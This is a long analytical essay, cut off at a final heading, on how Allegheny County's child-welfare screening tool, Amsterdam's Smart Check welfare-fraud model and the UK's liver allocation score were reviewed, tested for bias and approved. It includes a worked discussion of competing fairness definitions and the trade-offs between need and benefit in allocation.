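The reviewers noted that Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child-welfare system, and that bias might explain part of the difference. They compared the problem with predictive policing, where past stops and searches lead to more stops and searches. Child welfare seemed different to them because a high score leads first to a home visit, which can correct a mistaken score, and then to help.

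This step is the most questionable part of the review. The developers themselves wrote that investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families" and that society should want fewer of them. A visit may well show that the score was wrong, but by then an investigator has entered the family's home and may have questioned the children's teachers and relatives. Some investigations end with children being removed from their homes.

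The argument from accuracy also proves less than the reviewers thought. Even the best available predictor of removal can lead to too many or too few investigations, depending on the threshold, as the 1,000-case example showed. The evidence for accuracy was also thin at the time. The developers' 2017 report compares the tool with a checklist used in California, but the two were tested on different families and over different follow-up periods. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) later provided stronger evidence in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, which found that misses and false alarms both became less common after the launch, for both Black and white children.

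In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted the reviewers' conclusions. It gave screeners three hours of training, restricted access to the scores and hired two organisations to evaluate the tool. Dare and Gambrill had also asked for protocols on using information about relatives who were not the main focus of a call, but the county replied that privacy was not a relevant concern because screeners could already see all of these records. It also said that the score should never override a worker's judgement, which is hard to reconcile with a default that stands unless a supervisor agrees to lift it.

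Another change at launch deserved more discussion than it got. The developers had found that racial disparities were smaller when screeners had to arrange a short home visit before they could close a case, and the reviewers cited this as reassuring. The county had required these visits whenever a report involved a child aged six or younger. It then lowered that age to three and added other triggers, such as a family's fourth report in two years. In its reply, the county mentions the finding next to the new policy but doesn't explain how it would preserve the benefit with fewer compulsory visits to children aged four to six.

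### How independent the reviewers were

The county described Dare and Gambrill as "an independent team of ethicists". The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group, argues on its blog that "independent" is an exaggeration, and adds that one reviewer was a faculty colleague of one of the tool's creators.

A more serious problem is that the developers' report, in the county's own publication, lists both Dare and Gambrill as members of the consortium that won the contract in 2014. The county's introduction to the same volume leaves them out of its description of the team. Dare had also already argued, in a 2013 report for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, that predictive tools in child protection could meet the usual ethical standards for screening programmes.

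The reviewers' arguments may still be right, and experts have often already written about their field. But anyone who joins a bid has an interest in the project going ahead. If the county wanted an outside check, it needed at least one reviewer from outside the winning team.

### Which variables to keep

For its audit, the ACLU obtained from the county anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. It also received the weights for several versions of the tool and three months of live data from early 2021. Most of its analysis concerns the version in use in mid-2021. The ACLU asked the county for comments twice and had received none by the time it published.

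The audit opens with a footnote from the developers' report. The developers chose variables by their t-ratio, which measures the size of a variable's estimated effect relative to its uncertainty. They first dropped every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6, then re-estimated the model on 50 random samples and kept the variables that scored above 2.2. They called both cut-offs "rather arbitrary" and said they had settled on them by trying others. The ACLU objects that such a choice could determine whether a parent's mental-health diagnosis counts against the family.

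Taken alone, this is a weak criticism, because every method of selecting variables needs some cut-off and 2.2 is not obviously worse than 2. The ACLU's retraining experiment is more persuasive. The ACLU rebuilt the model without the juvenile probation records and compared the two versions on the developers' own accuracy measure, the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed had a higher score than one who was not. It fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Leaving out mental-health records, or all the variables that record whether someone had *ever* been in jail, on probation or eligible for benefits, also changed it by less than one percentage point.

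The experiment shows that the choice to use the records could not be made on grounds of accuracy, so including them was a value judgement. Using them had more effect on families than on accuracy. Someone had a juvenile probation record in 27% of reports involving Black households and 9% of other reports. At least one person had been in the county jail in 65% of reports involving Black households and 40% of the others. Families cannot change these records. Mental-health treatment could add up to three points to a score, but only if the parent had used public services, because private therapy probably doesn't appear in the county's data.

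The county said it wanted to base decisions on as much information as possible. A defender could add that removing the records, even if it lowered accuracy only slightly on average, might cause the score to miss a few children in real danger. That is a fair reason to keep the records, but somebody should have weighed it against the effect on families with old convictions or past illnesses.

### One score for the whole household

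The rule that a household receives the score of its highest-scoring child probably mattered more. The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old. A screener who saw only that child's score would see a low one. A screener who saw all three would know that the concern was about the 15-year-old. Under the county's rule, the whole family is classed as high-risk because one child has reached the cut-off and at least one is under 16. In later versions the screener sees only a "high risk" label, with no number, and the default is to investigate.

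There is a reasonable case for this, because screeners have to assess every child in the household, and county staff told the developers that it is somewhat arbitrary which child a record names as the victim. If the 15-year-old is at risk, ignoring the score of 18 would be a mistake.

But taking the highest score among a family's children makes large families look riskier. By design, about 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one such score (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share much of their history, so the true increase is smaller.

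The rule also widened the racial gap. When the ACLU looked at children individually, Black and other families received most scores at similar rates. When it applied the county's household rule to the same past reports, 33% of Black households fell into the high-risk group, compared with 20% of other households. Family size does not explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

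Testing had not revealed this because the developers mainly reported accuracy for individual children, while the county used the tool on households. When measured by household, the tool sometimes looked less accurate and produced more false alarms.

### Whether the tool widened or narrowed the racial gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion. Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, and other researchers can apply to the county for the data, but an independent replication would be valuable.

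Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports made between 2010 and September 2019, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law. Before the launch, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Comparing the gaps removes any change that affected both groups equally, but it assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. When the researchers adjusted for the type of allegation, the children's ages and similar factors, the gap shrank by 2.8 points.

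For removals within three months of a report, the researchers could add a control group of abuse allegations. The county must investigate these whatever the score, so the tool should not have affected them. Relative to this group, the racial gap in removals after other reports fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This result is less certain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%.

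Most of the improvement came from families with high scores. Screeners had previously investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white ones, and the default gave them less discretion to do so. Across all reports, the screening gap narrowed sharply and then partly widened again, but the reduction lasted among high-scoring families.

Rittenhouse and colleagues think the gap narrowed mainly because the tool brought more high-risk white families into the system, rather than because the county left more Black families alone. Among high-scoring families of both races, misses fell, but investigations that did not lead to a removal within six months became more common. The researchers argue that the benefits probably outweigh this drawback. They may be right, but that depends on how heavily a miss is weighed against such an investigation.

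The two sets of findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The ACLU looked at the labels the tool would assign and compared it with other possible designs. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions by staff with and without the tool. Suppose that screeners working alone investigate 50% of Black families and 40% of white families. With the tool, the rates are 48% and 41%, and with a version that lacks the household rule, they would be 46% and 41%. The tool would then narrow the gap from 10 points to 7, but the household rule would keep it 2 points wider than it needed to be.

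Dare and Gambrill asked only whether the tool would improve on existing practice. Judging by the 2026 evidence, it probably did. But every design that improves on existing practice passes this test, so the test cannot help a reviewer choose between those designs.

### What call screeners knew, and what they did when the score was wrong

The training included sample cases, in which screeners discussed how far a score should affect the decision, but it gave them little insight into the tool. They saw the score without an explanation or the values behind it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that screeners knew little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a collective "game" of learning more about it. According to the ACLU, another study found that some screeners disregarded a high score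 if they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty.

A software fault made it possible to measure how much screeners relied on the score. For a time after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Screeners had investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

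The screeners probably managed this because they had heard the allegation and could still open the original records, which were correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues reasonably ask whether screeners who have never worked without a score would do as well. Even these experienced screeners investigated more than half of the families the tool had wrongly marked, although other features of those cases may have justified some of the investigations.

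Staff overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels, which supports the county's claim that people remained in charge. It also means that what happened to families depended on how often screeners and supervisors departed from the written rule, so approving the rule was not the same as approving those outcomes.

### Which choices the reviewers approved

| Choice | What Dare and Gambrill wrote about it | Who made it |
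|---|---|---|
| Score families after a call, not at birth | Endorsed it, with reasons | County and developers |
| Use records on everyone named in a call | Accepted it, but asked for protocols | County |
| Show the highest score of any child | Described it without comment | Developers |
| Predict removal from home | Nothing on whether this was the right outcome | County and developers |
| Investigate by default from a score of 18 | No figure; home visits as "one possible response" to high scores | County and developers |
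| Keep variables with a t-ratio above 2.2 | Nothing | Developers |
| Recommend no investigation for low scores | Nothing; the county introduced this in 2018 | County and developers |

The household rule is the most revealing row. Dare and Gambrill understood the rule well enough to explain it in their opening summary, and their general approval covered it. But a one-sentence description gives a reader little reason to object. The developers had the data to show the reviewers the family with scores of 5, 10 and 18, or the share of Black and other households that each version of the rule would flag. Either would have given the reviewers something specific to approve or reject.

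The cut-off needed the same treatment. The reviewers recognised that any cut-off produces both kinds of error, but they did not discuss how many needless investigations would be acceptable for each child protected. The ACLU says the county and the developers together made the rules that turn scores into recommendations, and it names no official who took responsibility for them.

The county also kept changing those rules. From November 2018, it recommended screening out a report if every score was below 10 and every child was over 11. In October 2019, it widened the rule to include scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven. The wider rule spares more families an investigation but makes the county more likely to miss a child in danger. The county therefore needed a new judgement about how to weigh unnecessary investigations against missed cases, three years after Dare and Gambrill had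 given their approval.

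## Amsterdam: choosing a definition of fairness for welfare checks

Amsterdam looked for the kind of group difference that Allegheny County's reviewers missed in the household rule. Before the city's welfare tool, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), screened any live applications, officials wrote down what they meant by fair treatment and counted how often the tool wrongly flagged people from different groups. They also counted the same errors by their own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The tool still did badly in a 2023 pilot, and the city abandoned it.

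Most of the public evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, whose reporters were surprised to receive the city's files as soon as they asked. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows officials and critics, while Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the technical analysis. Data protection law barred the city from releasing individual records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures.

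### How Smart Check scored an application

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator.

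The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. They projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. They also knew the risks. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the resulting scandal, in which nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused, brought the government down in 2021.

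Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", which Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) describe in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*. The model gives each characteristic of an application its own score and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each contributed to the total. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

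Meuwese and colleagues caution that the model was only partly explainable, because complex statistics still determined the score for each characteristic. They add that the city never made clear why it needed machine learning, even though a simpler set of written rules would have been easier to explain.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that staff had assigned and that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, a difference that later caused trouble.

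### Four definitions of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compares four ways to measure whether the tool treated two groups equally. The table shows its results for the first version of the model.

| Definition | What it measures | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
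| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Three of the measures suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. But a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants, so an official who looked only at the false discovery rate could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

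City officials chose the false positive share. They reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that groups should bear this burden equally. They thought the false discovery rate was too narrow because it measured how efficient the predictions were.

This is a sensible reason, but the measure has a weakness. It divides the number of wrong flags in a group by all the applicants in that group, including those whose applications did need investigation and who therefore could not be wrongly flagged. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the tool wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's definition. Yet among applicants with nothing to investigate, the chance of a false alarm would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

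### Why the city could not satisfy every definition

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 200 applications have problems, and in group B, 100 do. In both groups, the tool catches 60% of the problem applications, and half of its flags are correct.

It therefore flags 120 problem applications and 120 honest ones in group A, and 60 of each in group B. Group A has 800 honest applicants and group B has 900, so the false alarm rates are 15% and 6.7%. An honest applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to face a needless check, even though the tool is equally precise and equally thorough in both groups.

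The general formula is

*F* = *C* × (1 − *V*) / *V* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *F* is the false-alarm rate among honest applicants, *C* is the share of problem applications the tool catches, *V* is the share of its flags that are correct, and *p* is the share of applications with problems. For group A this gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 15%, and for group B it gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 6.7%.

A tool that catches the same share of problems in each group makes more correct flags in the group with more problems. If its flags are equally precise in both groups, it also makes more false alarms there, and these fall on fewer honest people, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged. If *C* and *V* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *F* must differ too, unless the tool makes no false alarms or catches nothing.

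Amsterdam's definition leads to the same conflict. Wrong flags make up 12% of all applications in group A and 6% in group B. To bring group A down to 6% while keeping half of its flags correct, the tool could catch only 60 of the group's 200 problem applications. It would then find 30% of the problems in group A and 60% in group B, which some people would also call unfair.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the point when it says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. The formula rules out closing all the gaps while the groups' problem rates differ and the tool still makes mistakes. It also takes those problem rates as given, although in Amsterdam they depended on staff judgement and could reflect staff bias, like the removals in Allegheny County.

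### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on recent applications. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs had not prevented these differences, because other characteristics can be more common in one group than another.

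Caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Without this comparison, officials might have assumed that the old process was neutral.

The team tried to fix the model by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases are labelled "investigation-worthy". Counting each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter gives both groups the equivalent of 50 cases with that label. Adjusting the remaining cases in the opposite direction keeps each group's total at 100. A model trained on the reweighted data is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

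This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities on the city's chosen measure. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, saw the result as permission to continue "because it was fair".

The reweighted model was fair in one respect, but the team had not tried to correct other differences, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting made this worse. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, and that such biases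 would be hard to detect.

### Who approved the tool, and who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city also completed data protection and human rights assessments. It told the public on the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

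The elected city council had much less say. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and answered questions, but two more meetings did not persuade its members. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council advised the city to stop.

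Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of fraud. It also thought that processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

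In response, officials removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, used fewer inputs and took more care over personal data, and then continued with the project. De Koning doubts that the council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

These changes addressed the complaint about age, but not the objection to having such a tool. On proportionality, officials argued that a more accurate tool would subject fewer people to needless investigation. That was a claim about results, so the council could reasonably have asked for evidence before accepting it. But no improvement to the model could meet the demand for democratic control. In 2021 or 2022, when a refusal would have cost less, officials could have asked the elected council whether the city should have such a tool at all.

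### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran a live pilot of Smart Check, using it on real applications for a limited period before deciding whether to keep it. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies the city had consulted.

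Applicants could opt out, but none did. Before a flag could lead to an investigation, an employee worked through a checklist of six questions, such as whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The checklist was meant to stop staff from simply agreeing with the tool.

The table shows which applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, pilot |
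|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Dutch |
| By gender | Women | Men (by 14%) | Women (by 22%) |

The bias had reversed, and Lighthouse Reports also found that the tool led to more investigations but was not noticeably better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Çapkurt, citing the city's evaluation, also writes that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. The disagreement is difficult to settle because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening in the pilot, leaving no independent caseworker decisions on the same applications for comparison. The city could have collected both sets of decisions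 by running the tool alongside the caseworkers for a few months without showing them its scores, and nobody would have been investigated because of an untested score.

The reversal may also have been partly chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight, even if the tool treated men and women alike. If three-quarters of the flags were wrong, it would do so about one time in 18. The city therefore seems reasonable in calling the evidence inconclusive, at least for gender.

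### What only the pilot revealed

Before the pilot began, reviewers had considered the system's purpose, its inputs, the correction for nationality and the human checks after each flag. Their evidence about errors came from past applications. The pilot was the first test of the correction on new applicants, and it apparently did not work for them.

The city could have found other problems before the pilot. The tool flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that this threshold was too low. About half of the model's training cases had a problem. If only 7% of ordinary applications had one, and they otherwise resembled the training cases, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance of a problem, not 56%. (The odds fall from 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, to 1.27 × 7 / 93, or about 0.1.) Under the formula from the first section, a 56% threshold implies that a miss is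 slightly less bad than a false alarm, whereas a 9% threshold implies that it is about ten times as bad. The city already had the training and application percentages before the pilot. It could also have used the earlier test data to check for bias against parents.

Officials also seem not to have decided how large a difference between groups they would accept. De Zwart recommended ending the project in November 2023. Late that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty", and the city council agreed to the decision the following April. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable.

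If the city had set a limit in advance, it could also have worked out how long to run the pilot. Assuming half the flags were wrong, it would have needed roughly 5,500 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have brought in most or all of the applications it still needed. But testing for longer would also have meant putting more people through a system that might be discriminating against them.

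### Whether the review worked

Smart Check can be seen as a success for review because the city tested its tool, published details, let journalists examine it and stopped when the results were poor. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, and it ended the experiment within five months. Philadelphia and Durham, by contrast, kept using tools that caught far fewer serious offenders in new cases than in the data used to build them.

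Critics think the city's elected politicians should have debated whether to profile welfare applicants before the city spent years working out how to make the tool fair. IJmker says the city never set a policy on what kind of profiling is justified or even what counts as bias. De Zwart asks why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

The critics have the better argument about the order of decisions. A pilot can show whether a tool reduces needless investigations, but residents can still disagree about profiling if it does. The Participation Council raised that disagreement before the city had its first bias results, and officials treated it largely as advice on which variables to remove. The alderman did not resolve the disagreement either when he eventually stopped the project. He based his decision on the risk of discrimination, so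 a better-performing tool might have gone ahead.

If Amsterdam had refused the tool at the outset, its caseworkers would still have done the screening, and the city's own analysis had found their screening biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by stopping the pilot, the city also chose to return to that process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

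## United Kingdom: clinicians approve a formula for offering donor livers

Critics of Amsterdam's tool wanted a debate about its purpose before anyone built it. The UK's transplant service came closer to holding such a debate when it changed how it offers donor livers. Its clinicians compared several aims over about eight years, consulted patient groups and in 2015 approved the aim of giving each liver to the patient who would benefit most. But the formula they approved counts benefit only over the next five years, which matters a great deal to younger patients.

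Since March 2018, adults with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, have been considered for livers through a national list. When a liver becomes available, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, calculates each patient's Transplant Benefit Score. This is how long the patient can expect to live over the next five years with that liver, minus how long they can expect to live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The scheme covers only livers from brain-dead donors, which make up about half of all donor livers according to the British Liver Trust, a charity. When a donor's heart has stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose the recipient.

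The score is a statistical formula, not a learning system. Statisticians estimated its weights from past patients' records, and the weights change only when statisticians replace them. The score belongs with the other cases because it uses predictions about people to set priorities, and because the professionals who approved it said openly what they wanted it to achieve.

### Need, utility or benefit

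Under the old system, the local transplant centre received the first offer of a liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from shortly before the launch, sets out three alternatives. Under "need", the liver would go to the patient likely to die soonest without it. Under "utility", it would go to the patient likely to live longest after the operation, and under "benefit", to the patient with the biggest difference between these two predicted survival times.

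According to the British Liver Trust, allocating livers by need keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant. Allocating by utility gains more years of life from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die waiting. Allocating by benefit is a compromise between the two, but benefit is the hardest of the three to measure.

The scheme gives little weight to how long a patient has waited. The British Liver Trust says this is because research shows that counting waiting time does not help with need, utility or benefit. That reason is good only if a long wait does not in itself give a patient a claim to a liver.

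The service began work on the question in 2007. A conference in 2012 favoured offering livers according to benefit, a working group recommended this in 2014, and the Liver Advisory Group approved it in principle in May 2015, after scrutiny that included patient groups. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, the group's voting members are two clinicians from each transplant centre and a representative for child patients. Adult patients could comment on the formula but apparently had no vote.

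The clinicians also had a simulation, in which the statisticians used 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013 to work out what each rule would have done. They counted survival from the day a patient joined the list, so a rule could not score well simply by giving livers to the healthiest patients.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
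| Old system | 93 (7%) | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 (4%) | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 (7%) | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 (4%) | 5,262 |

Benefit performed best, and the service said it could save 45 more lives a year, the difference between 93 and 48. This estimate was optimistic because the simulation included livers from both kinds of donor, while the new scheme covered only one.

The comparison between need and benefit deserved more attention. The two rules led to the same number of deaths, and benefit added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4%, over need. Switching from the old system to need would have delivered 606 of the 681 patient-years gained by switching to benefit. On these figures, the choice that the clinicians had long debated made little difference to the overall results, which is odd because the two rules are supposed to favour different patients.

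### What the five-year limit does

The table compares two invented patients waiting for the same liver. The first three rows show what the formula uses. The last three add plausible figures for the rest of their lives, which the formula leaves out.

| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years of the next five, without a transplant | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Years of the next five, with a transplant | 4.8 | 4.2 |
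| **Score** | **0.8** | **2.2** |
| Years over a lifetime, without a transplant | 10 | 2.5 |
| Years over a lifetime, with a transplant | 35 | 13 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **25** | **10.5** |

The 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years from it. Better surgery could not change the order, because the score counts only the next five years, so the 30-year-old could score at most 5 − 4.0 = 1.0.

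The limit also changes what the score measures. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of those years, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The score is therefore roughly 4.5 minus the expected years without a transplant, and it ranks patients mainly by how soon they would die without one. The clinicians had endorsed ranking by benefit, but the limit produced a ranking close to one based on need. This would explain why the two rules did almost equally well in the simulation.

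At least one reviewer saw part of the problem two months before the approval. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. In its consultation response, *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* (Walmsley, 2015), the charity agreed that benefit was the best model in principle, but warned that the five-year cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also raised concerns about predictions that fewer young people, cancer patients and people with PSC would receive a liver in their first year on the list.

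The service therefore had an explanation of the flaw and a forecast of whom it would affect. It went ahead with the limit and set up a committee, including a patient group, to monitor the results. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have recognised how severe the effect on younger patients would be.

The developers said they stopped at five years because they had no data for a longer period. They built the models in 2014 from patients who had joined the list between 2006 and 2012, so they could not have followed anyone in that group for decades. But Walmsley's response cites a 2007 study of the life expectancy of liver recipients in the UK, so longer-term estimates existed, at least for survival after a transplant.

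There is also a fairness argument for the limit. Without it, the formula might favour younger patients so strongly that older patients would rarely get an offer, and a committee could reasonably decide to count everyone's next five years equally. That would have been a value judgement for the clinicians to make and defend, but the recorded reason for the limit was about data.

### Younger patients after the launch

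Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days for a liver, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The gap later grew to 156 days, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

Any rule based on the risk of death makes patients in less danger wait longer, so a longer wait is not unfair in itself. The evidence about very ill young patients is more serious. In 2024 Attia, Webb and colleagues published a modelling study, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. Its main finding, as quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response with other charities, was that older patients could have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease, even when the older patients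 were not ill enough to qualify for the list.

The five-year limit alone cannot explain this. If two patients would live equally long without a transplant, the limit only makes them score about the same. The formula must also be predicting that an older patient will die sooner than a younger one with similar test results. Some of that difference is probably justified. According to the same study, death rates on the list became equal across age groups after the scheme began, which suggests that the old system had left older patients at greater risk.

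The *Financial Times* brought the issue to wider attention in November 2023 through the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, she learned of the score by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it. No doctor could override the score, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

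Meredith discovered how much her age counted by using an online calculator built by surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. Users can see the effect of age by entering the same test results with two different ages, without understanding all 28 variables in the formula. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The 2024 study supports the weaker claim that many severely ill younger patients score below older patients who are less ill.

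It is unclear how much a longer time limit would help young patients. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which does not concern the UK scheme, estimated that a transplant added 4.9 years of life for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for older patients. These averages also count years only up to a fixed point, so they leave out some of the years young patients gain. But they suggest that a longer limit would not simply move the youngest patients to the front of the queue.

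### Patients with liver cancer

Cancer patients did badly for a different reason. The statisticians had built two models to predict survival without a transplant, one from 660 registrations of patients with liver cancer and the other from 3,859 registrations of patients without it. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the cancer model predicted a longer life for the same patient. A longer expected life without a transplant means a lower score, and for the first three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the scheme. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the case to argue for greater transparency.

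A clinician could have read every weight in both models without noticing the flaw, because it appeared only when somebody compared the two models' predictions. The presentation before the launch may even have reassured people, because the cancer patient had the highest score of its three example patients, at 764 days. The other two, who had different liver diseases, scored 690 and 304 days.

A low priority for cancer patients may be reasonable. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* concluded from American data that patients without the cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant, because their livers worked less well. That could justify giving the typical cancer patient a lower score, but not predicting that a patient would live longer if they also had a tumour.

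The monitoring committee noticed the problem. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 paper for the advisory group, records the committee's concern about the number of offers to cancer patients. When the statisticians re-estimated the models, they got unexpected results. A 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant paper describes how this led them to examine which year of registration the baseline used. The baseline had been the earliest year in the data, and the advisory group agreed to use the most recent group of years instead.

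The service introduced new weights in October 2022, more than four years after the launch. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. These corrections left the five-year limit in place.

### The service's reply and the 2025 review

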